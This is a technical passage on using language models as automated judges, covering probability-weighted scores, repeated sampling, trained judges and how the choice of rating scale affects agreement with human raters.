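Licht and colleagues tested whether weighted scores can measure how strongly a text shows some quality. They used 334 survey answers that express more or less fear of immigration, 935 campaign advertisements that differ in negativity, and 3,499 statements from congressional hearings that differ in grandstanding. People had compared the texts in pairs. From these choices, a Bradley-Terry model estimates a score z for each text, such that people choose text i over text j with probability

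P(i over j) = e^zᵢ / (e^zᵢ + e^zⱼ)

Language models then either rated each text from 1 to 9, with weighting, or compared texts in pairs as the people had done. Licht and colleagues also fine-tuned a far smaller model, DeBERTa-v3-large, on some of the human comparisons. The table gives Spearman correlations with the human scores. The prompts for Qwen2.5-72B included five examples.

| Method | Fear of immigration | Negative advertising | Grandstanding |
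|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B, weighted ratings | 0.87 | 0.92 | 0.66 |
| Qwen2.5-72B, pairwise comparisons | 0.84 | 0.87 | 0.56 |
| DeBERTa, fine-tuned on 500 pairs | 0.79 | 0.86 | 0.67 |
| DeBERTa, fine-tuned on 2,000 pairs | 0.89 | 0.89 | 0.73 |

Weighting ratings by their probabilities also tended to work better than taking the most likely rating. It did better for nearly every model and prompt on the advertising and grandstanding data, and in most cases it improved accuracy and reduced the size of errors on the immigration data.

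These models ordered texts more reliably by rating them one at a time than by comparing them, whereas people usually do better with comparisons. The advantage of ratings is clearest for order, though. For grandstanding, Qwen's comparisons had a lower root mean squared error (0.19, on a range from 0 to 1) than its weighted ratings (0.29). But comparisons take more computation, because the number of possible pairs grows with the square of the number of texts.

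Some of the remaining disagreement comes from the human scores. Licht and colleagues picked 60 pairs of immigration answers that Qwen's ratings and the human scores ranked in opposite order. Four people, two of them from the research team, compared each pair without knowing which text each method had ranked higher. The majority agreed with Qwen on 41 pairs and with the original human scores on one. These were extreme cases, but they suggest that 0.87 understates how well the judge ordered the texts.

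### Why confident judges gain less

The weighted score can differ from the most likely answer only if other answers have some probability. If a judge assigns a probability of 0.6 to a score of 4 and 0.4 to a score of 5, the weighted score is 4.4. With probabilities of 0.99 and 0.01, it is 4.01.

Larger models are often more confident. On the immigration data, the scores of Llama-3.1-8B and Llama-3.3-70B clustered at 6 to a similar degree, but the larger model was much more confident in its answers, so weighting smoothed its scores less. On the advertisements, Llama-3.3-70B answered 1 or 8 for most texts, and its normalised scores clustered near 0, 0.9 and 1 even after weighting. Without examples in the prompt, it ordered the advertisements almost as well as Qwen2.5-72B, with a Spearman correlation of 0.89 against 0.91, but its error was more than twice as large, at 0.29 against 0.13. A difference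 of 0.01 is enough to break a tie, so weighting can improve the order of texts while hardly changing the distances between them.

Size isn't the whole explanation. In Wang and colleagues' experiment, GPT-4o's probabilities were as spread out as Llama-3.1-8B's when neither model reasoned, yet GPT-4o had only half as many ties to break and gained less from weighting.

A judge's confidence may also have little to do with how people would answer. *Human-Residual Steering* (Lyu, Do and Pergola, 2026) compared judges' score probabilities with the distribution of individual human raters' scores. It used the Jensen-Shannon distance, which is 0 for identical distributions and 0.83 for distributions that don't overlap. For Qwen2.5-7B, the distance averaged 0.565 over 14 benchmarks. If such a judge gives a score of 4 a probability of 0.6, that doesn't imply that 60% of people would choose 4.

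The simplest correction is temperature scaling, which raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to add up to 1. With T = 3, probabilities of 0.99 and 0.01 become 0.82 and 0.18, and the weighted score in the example moves from 4.01 to 4.18. In the experiment, temperature scaling reduced the average distance to 0.476, and a more flexible correction of the probabilities reduced it to 0.377. Lyu and colleagues' own method, which adjusts the model's internal state at one layer, reduced it to 0.352 and raised the average Spearman correlation with human scores from 0.449 to 0.579. All three methods need training texts that each have several individual human ratings.

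### Missing probabilities and long numbers

Many commercial services return no token probabilities, or only those of the most probable tokens. Licht and colleagues received the top 20 from GPT-4o, and that list typically lacked at least one of the nine possible scores for more than 90% of texts. The missing scores probably matter little, since each is less probable than every token in the list. GPT-4o's weighted ratings of the advertisements were about as good as those of the large open models.

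A wide scale makes the sum harder to compute. *Semantic Containment as a Fundamental Property of Emergent Misalignment* (2026) follows a protocol from Turner and colleagues in which GPT-4o rates answers from 0 to 100. The final score is the sum of each number times its probability, so if 30 has a probability of 0.6 and 40 has 0.4, the score is 34. This is simple if each number is one token, but a list of 20 tokens covers at most 20 of the 101 scores, so dividing by their total probability matters more than on a short scale.

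If the model writes each digit separately, the probability of a score is the product of the probabilities of its digits, each given the digits before it. Suppose the first digit is 8 with probability 0.7 and 9 with probability 0.3. After an 8, the model writes 5 with probability 0.8 and 0 with probability 0.2. After a 9, it writes 5 or 0 with probability 0.5 each.

| Score | Calculation | Probability |
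|---|---|---|
| 80 | 0.7 × 0.2 | 0.14 |
| 85 | 0.7 × 0.8 | 0.56 |
| 90 | 0.3 × 0.5 | 0.15 |
| 95 | 0.3 × 0.5 | 0.15 |

The weighted score is 86.55. A full calculation would also include the chance that the model stops after one digit, since 8 is also a valid score. Decimal scores have the same problem. A 1–9 scale avoids it and loses little granularity, because the weighting produces the values in between.

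Services often withhold token probabilities for reasoning models, and some of these models ignore or reject the temperature setting. The user then can't control how much the answers vary, though repeated answers may still differ because the reasoning differs.

### Averaging repeated answers

When token probabilities aren't available, the share of repeated answers that give each score can be used instead. Liu and colleagues did this for GPT-4, which didn't provide token probabilities at the time. They sampled 20 answers for each summary at a temperature of 1, so their GPT-4 results are based on repeated sampling.

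If single answers have a standard deviation of σ and are independent, the average of n answers has a standard error of

standard error = σ / √n

Halving the error therefore takes four times as many answers. For both summaries in the first example, σ is 0.6. The table shows how often averages of n answers would rank them correctly. The figures for more than one answer use a bell-curve approximation.

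| Answers per summary | Standard error of each average | Right order | Tie | Wrong order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.60 | 45% | 42% | 13% |
| 5 | 0.27 | 79% | 12% | 9% |
| 10 | 0.19 | 90% | 5% | 5% |
| 20 | 0.13 | 98% | 1% | 1% |

Token probabilities would separate the two summaries with a single call. The computation needed for sampling depends mostly on how much reasoning the judge writes. Extra answers add little computation if the judge writes only a number and the service can return several answers to one prompt, but if the judge writes a page of reasoning each time, it has to generate twenty pages for twenty answers.

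Averaging repeated answers adds nothing when they are all identical. A judge that gives one score a probability of 0.99 will return that score ten times in a row about 90% of the time. Separating two texts with weighted scores of 4.01 and 3.99 would take roughly 200 answers for each, and it's doubtful that such a small difference means anything. Raising the temperature produces more varied answers but can make them worse, as may have happened with the ten-answer averages of Stureborg and colleagues. Averaging removes only random error, not a consistent bias such as scoring every text one point too high.

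### Judges trained to predict a number

Fine-tuning usually teaches a judge to predict the right token, with no regard for how far off a wrong number is. If the right score is 1, the usual loss, called cross-entropy, treats probability on 5 no differently from probability on 2. Chiang, Lee and Lukasik (2025), in *TRACT*, instead train the judge on the error of its weighted score. With x for the text and instructions, c for the reasoning and y* for the right score, the judge learns to minimise

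loss = λ · (Σ p(s | x, c) · s − y*)² − log p(c, y* | x)

The first term is the squared error of the weighted score. The second is cross-entropy, which trains the judge to write the reasoning and the correct score. The two terms complement each other. For example, if the correct score is 4, splitting the probability evenly between 3 and 5 gives a weighted score of 4 and a squared error of zero, but cross-entropy penalises the split heavily because 4 has no probability. Chiang and colleagues set λ to 1 in their main experiments.

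Training has two stages. In the first, the judge learns from about 100,000 examples with reasoning and scores by GPT-4. This works badly on its own because the judge must write its own reasoning in real use. On the training texts, its root mean squared error was 0.12 when it read GPT-4's reasoning but 0.63 when it wrote its own. In the second stage, the first judge writes new reasoning for every training text. Chiang and colleagues discard its scores, pair the reasoning with the original correct scores, and train a fresh copy of the starting model on the result. The final judge's error was 0.45, whether it read the reasoning it was trained on or wrote its own.

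They tested several versions built on Mistral-7B. The table gives the average Pearson correlation with the reference scores of four test sets.

| Loss used in training | Reasoning in the training data | Final score | Pearson |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | GPT-4's | Written answer | 0.557 |
| Squared error | None | Weighted | 0.623 |
| Cross-entropy | The first-stage judge's | Written answer | 0.521 |
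| Cross-entropy | The first-stage judge's | Weighted | 0.617 |
| Both terms | GPT-4's (first stage only) | Weighted | 0.556 |
| Both terms | The first-stage judge's (full TRACT) | Weighted | 0.650 |

The third and fourth rows use the same training and differ only in how the final score is computed. Weighting alone raised the correlation by 0.096, and adding squared error to the training loss raised it by another 0.033, so most of the improvement doesn't require a special loss. The gain from weighting is unusually large for a judge that reasons before scoring. The training data paired the first judge's reasoning with scores that the reasoning didn't always support, so this version probably learned to stay uncertain about the score after reasoning.

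GPT-4 wrote the training data, including the scores, and the first test set comes from the same collection. TRACT reached 0.931 on that set but only 0.518 to 0.593 on the other three. The high figure mainly shows that a small judge can learn to imitate a larger one.

Zhang and colleagues extended the idea with reinforcement learning, in which a model tries out answers and training makes those that earn a high reward more likely. The judge writes 16 pieces of reasoning for each text, and each piece earns a higher reward the closer its weighted score is to the correct one. On the same four test sets, this raised the average Pearson correlation of a Mistral-7B judge from 0.632 with TRACT to 0.679. The larger Qwen3-32B rose from 0.527 without training to 0.710.

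Such judges gain little from repeated answers. Averaging the weighted scores from ten pieces of reasoning raised the Mistral judge's correlation only from 0.679 to 0.681. Chiang and colleagues also found that TRACT's results stayed level with more samples, while judges that gave written answers kept improving. Few people who need a judge have 100,000 scored examples, but Licht and colleagues' results suggest that one or two thousand human comparisons can be enough for a small model that measures a single quality.

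### Choosing a method

Someone setting up a judge can use about fifty typical texts to choose among the most likely answer, the weighted score and the sample average.

1. Choose a scale on which every answer is a single token, such as 1–5 or 1–9, and find out whether the service returns token probabilities.
2. If it does, compute the weighted score and divide by the total probability of the valid scores. If that total is often well below 1, change the prompt so that the judge writes only a number at that point.
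3. Look at the probability of the likeliest answer. If it is nearly always above 0.99, weighting may break ties but will hardly change the distances between texts. For a simple criterion, try the prompt without reasoning.
4. If the criterion needs reasoning, run the judge three times on each text. Where the weighted scores differ noticeably between runs, average several runs. Otherwise one is enough.
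5. If there are no probabilities, collect five answers for each text. If nearly all five agree, keep a single answer. If not, calculate the typical standard deviation σ within a text and choose n = (σ / e)², where e is the largest acceptable standard error. With σ = 0.6 and e = 0.15, that means 16 answers.
6. Keep the likeliest answer if people have to justify each score by the description of that point on the scale. It is also worth testing the rounded weighted score for this purpose.
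7. Compare the remaining candidates on texts with human ratings. To compare their order, use tau-a or the share of pairs in the right order, with half credit for ties, rather than tau-b. If the numbers themselves matter, compare absolute agreement as well.

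## Choosing the number of points by agreement with human raters

Weighting and averaging produce scores between the points of a scale, but someone still has to choose how many points the scale should have. The direct way is to run the judge on several scales and see on which one it agrees best with human raters. Researchers who have tried this reached different answers, partly because some measured whether the judge gave the same scores as people and others measured whether it ranked the texts in the same order.

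### Twelve people and six models on three ranges

Li and colleagues had twelve graduate students and six models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash, rate 150 texts, 25 from each of six benchmarks. Every person and every model used three scales, 0–5, 0–10 and 0–100, and the people used each scale in a separate session, about a week or more apart. For each text and scale, Li and colleagues averaged the people's scores and the models' scores separately, then measured the absolute agreement between the two averages with the intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC). The table gives the ICC for each benchmark.

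| What the raters scored | 0–5 | 0–10 | 0–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity of two sentences (STS-B) | 0.905 | 0.878 | 0.928 |
| Toxicity of a statement (ToxiGen) | 0.862 | 0.832 | 0.834 |
| Choices in moral dilemmas (MoralChoice) | 0.891 | 0.843 | 0.857 |
| News summaries (SummEval) | 0.582 | 0.463 | 0.567 |
| Truthfulness of answers (TruthfulQA) | 0.565 | 0.404 | 0.476 |
| Chatbot answers (MT-Bench) | 0.517 | 0.570 | 0.470 |
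| All 150 texts | 0.853 | 0.805 | 0.840 |

The 0–5 scale has the highest ICC overall and on four of the six benchmarks. The 0–100 scale has the highest ICC on sentence similarity, and the 0–10 scale has the highest on chatbot answers. The 0–5 scale also has the lowest overall normalised error, at 0.111, compared with 0.122 for 0–10 and 0.115 for 0–100.

Agreement on summaries, truthfulness and chatbot answers is much weaker than the overall figures. The plain average of the six benchmarks is only 0.72 for the 0–5 scale, 0.67 for 0–10 and 0.69 for 0–100. Pooling the benchmarks probably raises the overall figures because people and models easily agree, for example, that a harmless statement should get a lower score for toxicity than a good chatbot answer should get for quality.

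The ICC also depends on how much the texts' true scores vary. If each rater's errors have a standard deviation of 0.1 on the normalised range and the true scores have a standard deviation of 0.2, the ICC is 0.04/(0.04 + 0.01) = 0.80. If the true scores have a standard deviation of 0.1 and the errors stay the same, the ICC is 0.50. This may be why the chatbot answers have the lowest ICC on the 0–5 scale and also the lowest error, 0.085.

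Li and colleagues also measured how well each model's normalised scores agreed across scales, using all 5,497 texts. The average ICC across the six models was 0.96 for moral choices and 0.95 for toxicity, but only 0.74 for chatbot answers. Some of the disagreement is random because the models ran at a temperature of 1, and the paper reports no rerun on the same scale that would show how much. Still, Kim and colleagues found a similar difference between tasks at temperature 0. When they replaced a 0–5 scale with each of twelve others, an average of 19.9% of GPT-5-mini's scores moved by more than a tenth of the range on tasks that need a judgement of quality, compared with 11.8% on tasks with checkable answers.

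### How certain the order of the three ranges is

Li and colleagues' main tables give no confidence intervals, but the number of texts allows a rough estimate. With n texts, the standard error of an ICC is about

s = (1 − ICC²) / √n

For 150 texts and an ICC of 0.853, s is 0.022, so the 95% interval runs from about 0.81 to 0.90. Intervals this wide or wider are common. For example, *Scalable AI-based clinical communication training and automated assessment* (2026) reports an ICC of 0.746 for its judge, with an interval from 0.640 to 0.830.

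Overlapping intervals don't settle which scale is better, because the same texts produced all three ICCs. A text that people and models disagree about on one scale will often cause disagreement on another too. If ρ is the correlation between the errors of two ICCs, the standard error of their difference is

√(s₁² + s₂² − 2ρ·s₁·s₂)

The difference between 0–5 and 0–10 is 0.048, which would be statistically significant if ρ were above about 0.6. That is plausible, but checking it requires the raw scores. The difference between 0–5 and 0–100 is 0.013, which would be significant only if ρ exceeded 0.96, so the experiment can't show which of these two scales agrees better with human raters. Results for single benchmarks are far less certain. With 25 texts, the ICC of 0.517 for chatbot answers could plausibly be from 0.15 to 0.75, so the two exceptions may be due to chance.

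The poor result for 0–10 may also be due more to a few of the human raters than to the models. The six men's agreement with the models fell from 0.839 on the 0–5 scale to 0.751 on the 0–10 scale, while the six women's fell only from 0.831 to 0.805. The men also agreed less with each other on 0–10 (0.836, compared with 0.904 on 0–5), while the women agreed with each other equally well on both scales. One or two men using the 0–10 scale erratically could have caused both declines among the men.

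A further test can't rule that out. Llama and Gemini agreed better with people on 0–5 than on 0–10 at all four temperatures, but all eight comparisons used the same human ratings. In the same test, Gemini's ICC on the 0–100 scale was 0.704 at a temperature of 0.7 and 0.784 at a temperature of 1, so a gap of 0.013 means little.

The prompts are another reason to doubt the advantage of 0–5. As printed, the prompts for chatbot answers, summaries and truthfulness specify a 0–5 scale, and the one for moral choices specifies 0–100. Each has a placeholder for the range only in its last line. Li and colleagues state that only the range varied, so they presumably changed the rest of each prompt to match. If they didn't, some models received contradictory instructions. The prompts for sentence similarity and toxicity use placeholders throughout. On those two benchmarks, the average ICC is 0.884 for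 0–5, 0.855 for 0–10 and 0.881 for 0–100, so the advantage of 0–5 over 0–100 nearly disappears.

The experiment can't show whether whole numbers work better than decimals, because all three scales allowed decimals. It also doesn't show which range a judge should use to match existing human ratings on a 1–5 scale, because people and models changed scales together.

### Search results on scales of 2 to 11 points

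Godfrey, Nie and colleagues (2025), in *Likert or Not*, compared whole-number scales on a different task, judging how relevant documents are to a search query. A keyword search supplied 100 documents for each query. GPT-4o rated every document separately, and the researchers sorted the documents by score. They measured the quality of the resulting order with NDCG@10, which looks only at the first ten places. If gᵢ is the human relevance grade of the document in place i,

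DCG = Σ gᵢ / log₂(i + 1), summed over places 1 to 10

NDCG@10 = DCG / (DCG of the best possible order)

A relevant document counts fully if ranked first and less if ranked lower, and a perfect order scores 1. The last column of the table is for list ranking, in which the model sees several documents at once and ranks them without scoring them.

| Dataset | 2 points | 3 | 5 | 7 | 11 | List ranking |
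|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web passages, 2019 | 0.645 | 0.711 | 0.736 | 0.747 | 0.737 | 0.747 |
| Web passages, 2020 | 0.636 | 0.685 | 0.698 | 0.709 | 0.697 | 0.700 |
| Covid | 0.776 | 0.814 | 0.820 | 0.851 | 0.849 | 0.852 |
| NFCorpus (medicine) | 0.371 | 0.387 | 0.390 | 0.399 | 0.395 | 0.404 |
| Touché (arguments) | 0.427 | 0.417 | 0.400 | 0.387 | 0.359 | 0.373 |
| DBPedia | 0.395 | 0.427 | 0.437 | 0.436 | 0.440 | 0.470 |
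| SciFact (scientific claims) | 0.706 | 0.730 | 0.744 | 0.758 | 0.753 | 0.799 |
| Signal (tweets) | 0.333 | 0.338 | 0.343 | 0.337 | 0.351 | 0.334 |
| News | 0.429 | 0.472 | 0.479 | 0.484 | 0.487 | 0.531 |
| Robust04 (news) | 0.547 | 0.597 | 0.630 | 0.634 | 0.638 | 0.639 |
| Average | 0.527 | 0.558 | 0.568 | 0.574 | 0.571 | 0.585 |

A three-point scale achieves about two thirds of the average gain in agreement from moving from two points to seven, and a five-point scale achieves 86% of it. The seven-point scale did best on five datasets and the eleven-point scale on four. Godfrey and colleagues give no intervals for these comparisons, and the differences of about 0.01 between the five-, seven- and eleven-point scales could easily be noise.

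On Touché, each point added to the scale made the ranking worse. Godfrey and colleagues suspect that their general prompt about relevance didn't suit a dataset made for finding good arguments. List ranking with an equally general prompt also did poorly there, which supports this explanation. A finer scale lets the judge apply the prompt's criterion more precisely, which doesn't help if the prompt sets the wrong criterion.

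These results use the judge's most likely answer as its score. Godfrey and colleagues cite an earlier study by Zhuang and colleagues that used probability-weighted scores and got worse results with ten or more points than with two. The studies used different models, but a difference is also to be expected because weighting already breaks most ties, so extra points on the scale add less.

Godfrey and colleagues tested whether four models rank documents better by comparing them in a list or by scoring them one at a time on an eleven-point scale. Researchers had generally believed that comparing works better, but most of their tests had used yes/no scores. Across ten datasets, list ranking was significantly better in only 9 of the 40 combinations of model and dataset, all of them on DBPedia, SciFact and News, and it used about 3.4 times as many tokens as scoring. On two private collections of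 tax documents, which the models can't have memorised, list ranking was better in nearly every case, though only slightly for GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

### Why order and numbers favour different scales

The 0–10 range ranked last in Li and colleagues' study, while eleven whole-number points ranked near the top in Godfrey and colleagues'. The results are compatible because NDCG measures how well a judge separates documents, and the ICC measures how close its values are to the right ones.

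Suppose people grade five documents 3, 2, 1, 0 and 0 on a scale from 0 to 3. One judge answers yes or no and says yes to the first three. Another uses a 0–10 scale and gives 9, 8, 7, 6 and 5.

| | Yes/no judge | 0–10 judge |
|---|---|---|
| Normalised scores (people: 1, 0.67, 0.33, 0, 0) | 1, 1, 1, 0, 0 | 0.9, 0.8, 0.7, 0.6, 0.5 |
| NDCG | 0.895 on average | 1 |
| ICC | 0.78 | 0.46 |

The yes/no judge can't rank the three relevant documents, so their order is random and the NDCG drops. The 0–10 judge ranks everything correctly but gives two worthless documents scores of at least 5. A judge using a 0–10 scale need not score so high, but extra points improve a ranking only if the judge uses them in the right order. To improve absolute agreement, the scores must also be close to those of the human raters.

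When the items being compared differ widely in quality, a change of scale may shift their scores a lot without changing their ranking. Kim and colleagues used six scales to score eight models' answers to two sets of prompts. The two most unusual scales lowered the average score on the open-ended prompts by more than 9 points out of 100, but the eight models ranked in the same order on all six scales.

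### Tests on other tasks

Arabzadeh and Clarke (2025), in *Benchmarking LLM-based Relevance Judgment Methods*, ranked competing search systems by GPT-4o's relevance scores and compared this ranking with the one from human scores. They tried a yes/no prompt and one with four levels. They also had the model break each query into ten smaller questions and rate whether a document answered them, using either yes/no or a scale from 1 to 5. The table gives Kendall's tau between the two rankings in three annual contests.

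| Method | 2019 | 2020 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes/no | 0.869 | 0.922 | 0.904 |
| Four levels | 0.920 | 0.894 | 0.890 |
| Ten questions, yes/no | 0.794 | 0.881 | 0.711 |
| Ten questions, average of 1–5 ratings | 0.863 | 0.890 | 0.832 |

For overall relevance, neither the yes/no scale nor the four-level scale is consistently better. The two prompts came from different research groups, so they differed in more than the scale, and each contest had only 43 to 57 queries. For the ten questions, the 1–5 scale did better every year.

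Comparisons of scale length seem to be rare in other fields. Sato and colleagues compared three ranges on translations, but in other translation research the range varies from study to study. *Prompting Strategy Effects Depend on the Judge* (2026) includes prompts with a 1–5 scale, and *SSA-COMET* (2025) includes one with a 0–100 scale. Essay researchers mostly measure agreement with quadratic weighted kappa, according to *Agreement Between Large Language Models and Human Raters in Essay Scoring* (2025), and usually use the same scale as the human raters.

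*RubricsTree* (2026) compared a long list of yes/no checks with overall ratings of health advice. Agreement with six experts was much higher for the checks (ICC 0.876) than for the overall ratings (0.291). But the checks also spelled out the criteria in far more detail, so the comparison doesn't show that the scale caused the higher agreement.

The table brings together the tests that compared scales against human ratings.

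| Test | Scales | Task | Statistic | Best scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | 0–5, 0–10, 0–100, decimals allowed | Six tasks | ICC | 0–5, with 0–100 too close to separate |
| Godfrey and colleagues | 2 to 11 whole-number points | Search relevance | NDCG@10 | 7, with 11 close behind |
| Arabzadeh and Clarke | Yes/no, four levels | Search relevance | Kendall's tau for systems | Four levels in 2019, yes/no in 2020 and 2021 |
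| Arabzadeh and Clarke | Yes/no, 1–5 | Ten questions per search | Kendall's tau for systems | 1–5 |
| Stureborg and colleagues | 1–5, 1–10, 1–100 and two others | News summaries | Kendall's tau | 1–10 for single answers |
| Sato and colleagues | 1–5, 0–9, 1–100 | Translation, grammatical correction | Pearson | Depends on the model |
| Jo and colleagues | 3 to 21 points | Film reviews | Spearman | Little difference, three whole-number points worst |
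| *RubricsTree* | Yes/no checks, overall rating | Health advice | ICC | Yes/no checks, but the criteria also changed |

Very short scales usually do worse when the ranking of outputs matters, and no test shows a reliable gain from going beyond about ten points. Between five and ten points, the evidence doesn't favour any particular number. The task probably affects agreement more than the scale. In 13 healthcare studies covered by *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026), correlations between judges and experts ranged from 0.40 to 0.94.

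### The case for pass or fail

In *Why do you recommend binary (pass/fail) evaluations instead of 1-5 ratings* (2025), Hamel Husain advises engineers who test AI products to start with pass/fail labels. He argues that on a 1-5 scale, people disagree about what separates a 3 from a 4, choose middle values to avoid hard decisions, and need larger samples to detect a difference. A pass/fail label is quicker to give and makes people decide what counts as a failure.

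Human raters often agree more on a yes-or-no verdict than on a degree. *The Granularity Gap* (2026), a study of models that flatter their users, reports an average kappa between raters of 0.58 for whether an answer was flattering and only 0.21 for how flattering it was on a 1–5 scale. But unweighted kappa exaggerates this difference because it treats a one-point disagreement the same as a four-point one. Suppose two raters each use all five points equally often, match exactly on 40% of texts, and differ by one point on the rest, with the disagreements spread evenly along the scale. Their kappa is (0.40 − 0.20)/(1 − 0.20) = 0.25. If the same ratings are converted to pass or fail, with 1 and 2 as a fail, the raters disagree only on the 15% of texts where one gave 2 and the other gave 3, and kappa rises to (0.85 − 0.52)/(1 − 0.52) = 0.69.

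In *Aggregate vs. Personalized Judges in Business Idea Evaluation* (2026), experts' agreement on exact scores was often close to zero, but they overlapped more in which ideas they put in their top half. This comparison needs similar care because the overlap measure divides the number of ideas both experts chose by the number either chose, so two experts who picked their halves at random would score about 0.33.

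Reducing a scale to two levels doesn't always raise agreement with human raters, and the result depends on where the scale is split. In *Judging the Judges* (2025), one GPT-4o judge's agreement with people on search relevance was 0.50 on a four-level scale, 0.42 when the top three levels counted as relevant, and 0.31 when only the highest did.

Husain's point about sample size holds only if graded ratings are much noisier than pass/fail labels. A pass/fail label that splits the texts evenly has a correlation of 0.80 with the unrounded opinion behind it, so comparing two averages takes about 1.6 times (1/0.80²) as many texts as with unrounded opinions. If 90% of texts pass, it takes nearly three times as many. A five-point scale with steps of one standard deviation takes only about 10% more texts than unrounded opinions.

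The main objection to pass/fail grading is that it discards differences of degree. When people considered one document the best available and another merely acceptable, Arabzadeh and Clarke's yes/no judge gave both the same answer 77% of the time. This matters when choosing among several good texts, but much less when only filtering out bad ones.

Husain suggests recovering degrees of quality by counting how many of several yes/no checks an answer passes. For example, checking for each of five expected facts gives a score from 0 to 5. This is close to Likert's original method of adding up several items, and it lets an engineer see which fact is missing. But it depends on good checks. Arabzadeh and Clarke's ten yes/no questions, which a model wrote from the query alone, did worse than a single yes/no verdict in all three years.

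Adding a middle option is a compromise, but researchers must decide in advance how to count it. *AgentJudgeBench* (2026) ranked judges before and after converting their verdicts of 0, 0.5 and 1 to yes or no. The two rankings had a correlation of only 0.03. The conversion counted every 0.5 as correct, so judges that often gave 0.5 rose in the ranking. *Conversation-as-Data RAG* (2026) chose a scale of 0, 1 and 2 because an earlier 10-point judge had separated only three levels of quality: 1–2, 3–5 and 6–10. That is a reason to doubt the 10-point scale, but it doesn't show that a judge using a three-point scale would put the boundaries in the same places.

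A pass/fail scale is sensible when the score leads to a single decision and people can describe what fails. If the standard might change later, a short graded scale is safer because the cut-off can be moved without anyone rating the texts again.

### A pilot for choosing the scale

Studies agree so little that a small test on the texts the judge will rate is worth running. The judge of news summaries can serve as an example.

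Researchers should first choose the agreement statistic and write it down before anyone sees a score, so that they don't pick the one that favours their preferred scale. If the judge will choose the better of two summaries, the share of pairs it puts in the right order is suitable, with half credit for ties. If its average scores will appear in a report, the ICC is better. If it will block bad summaries, the statistic should measure agreement at the cut-off. *BenGER* (2026), a benchmark of legal reasoning, measures agreement on pass or fail separately because a high correlation doesn't guarantee it. When nearly all texts pass or nearly all fail, kappa can be low even though the judge and the human raters rarely disagree. In *MHSafeEval* (2026), a judge of harmful counselling agreed with experts on 78% to 87% of dialogues, but kappa was only 0.33 to 0.39. It helps to report bad texts that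 pass separately from good texts that fail.

Three candidate scales are enough for the summaries: whole numbers from 1 to 5, the same range with one decimal place, and whole numbers from 0 to 10. The criteria should be the same for all three, and every mention of the range in a prompt has to match the scale being used. Comparing the first two scales tests whether decimals improve agreement with human raters, and comparing the first and third tests whether a longer scale does.

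The human raters should use one scale for all the summaries, so that only the judge's scale varies. The choice of raters can matter more than the choice of scale. Narayanan (2026), in *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge*, compared one judge with two groups who had rated the same 1,600 summaries. The judge's scores correlated at 0.43 to 0.61 with those of three experts, but at only 0.03 to 0.07 with those of five crowd workers. The raters should therefore resemble the people whose opinion counts. Agreement among several judges is no substitute for agreement with people. *Agreement Without Alignment* (2026) found that clearer criteria made judges agree more with each other but not with people.

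The summaries should be a random sample of real ones, because picking equal numbers of good, middling and bad texts widens the range of quality and raises the ICC. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) notes this effect about its own sample.

Before the real test, each prompt should pass a quick check on obviously good and bad summaries. *Agreement Without Alignment* used 30 such items. A judge failed if it scored any bad item above its good counterpart, tied more than one pair, or gave unreadable answers on more than 10% of first attempts.

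The next step is to split the rated summaries at random into two halves. The first half is for trying out the candidates, fixing the wording and picking the most promising one. It can also be used to fit a correction for judges that are consistently too generous or too harsh. In *Close in Order, Off in Scale*, Rangel (2026) used 100 human-scored essays for such a correction. With the correction, essay length alone predicted human marks better than any single model did (weighted kappa 0.69). A pilot should therefore include text length as a baseline.

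The second half is for a single comparison between the chosen candidate and the default, here 1–5. A paired bootstrap shows how far the difference could be due to the choice of texts:

1. Draw summaries at random from the second half until there are as many as it contains, putting each one back after drawing it. Some will appear several times and others not at all.
2. Compute the statistic for both scales on the drawn summaries and subtract one from the other.
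3. Repeat this 10,000 times.
4. Discard the lowest 2.5% and the highest 2.5% of the differences. The rest span the 95% interval.

The test is paired because both scales use the same draw. If the sample contains several summaries of each article, the draw should select articles, each with all its summaries, just as Godfrey and colleagues drew whole queries rather than documents.

The number of texts needed depends on how well the judge agrees with people. If both ICCs are near 0.85 and their errors have a correlation of 0.8, about 130 texts in the second half are enough to measure the difference to within 0.03. If the ICCs are near 0.55, like those for summaries in Li and colleagues' experiment, it takes about 830. A smaller sample can still rule out a large difference.

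If a 0–10 scale improves agreement with human raters by 0.02 over a 1–5 scale, and the interval for the difference runs from −0.01 to 0.05, the 1–5 scale is the better choice because each of its points has a description and the possible gain from switching is small. An interval from 0.02 to 0.08 would justify switching to 0–10. If the interval ran from −0.10 to 0.14, the pilot would be too small to decide, and the money would be better spent on more human ratings than on testing more scales.

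## Comparing judges that score on different scales

Most people can choose among several models, and they start by looking up how well each has agreed with human raters. If the published tests used different scales, the worse judge may have the higher agreement figure, even when the texts and raters are the same. The table gives the ICC between each model that Li and colleagues tested and the average of their twelve human raters, with the normalised error in parentheses.

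| Judge | 0–5 | 0–10 | 0–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.816 (0.135) | 0.760 (0.141) | 0.810 (0.130) |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.782 (0.154) | 0.749 (0.156) | 0.784 (0.149) |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.744 (0.154) | 0.728 (0.140) | 0.744 (0.155) |
| Qwen3 32B | 0.731 (0.150) | 0.684 (0.158) | 0.714 (0.157) |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 0.696 (0.176) | 0.670 (0.181) | 0.624 (0.191) |
| Mistral 7B | 0.596 (0.217) | 0.592 (0.220) | 0.643 (0.202) |

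GPT-4o has the highest ICC on every scale, but its ICC on 0–10 (0.760) is lower than Gemini's on 0–5 (0.782), so a reader who saw only those two figures would choose Gemini. DeepSeek agrees with human raters more than Mistral does on 0–5 (0.696 against 0.596) but slightly less on 0–100 (0.624 against 0.643).

The reversal is weak evidence that Mistral is better on 0–100. With 150 texts, each of these ICCs has a standard error of about 0.05, so chance could easily explain Mistral's lead of 0.019. DeepSeek also still has the lower error on 0–100. A safer conclusion is that DeepSeek's ICC lead on 0–5 doesn't appear on 0–100.

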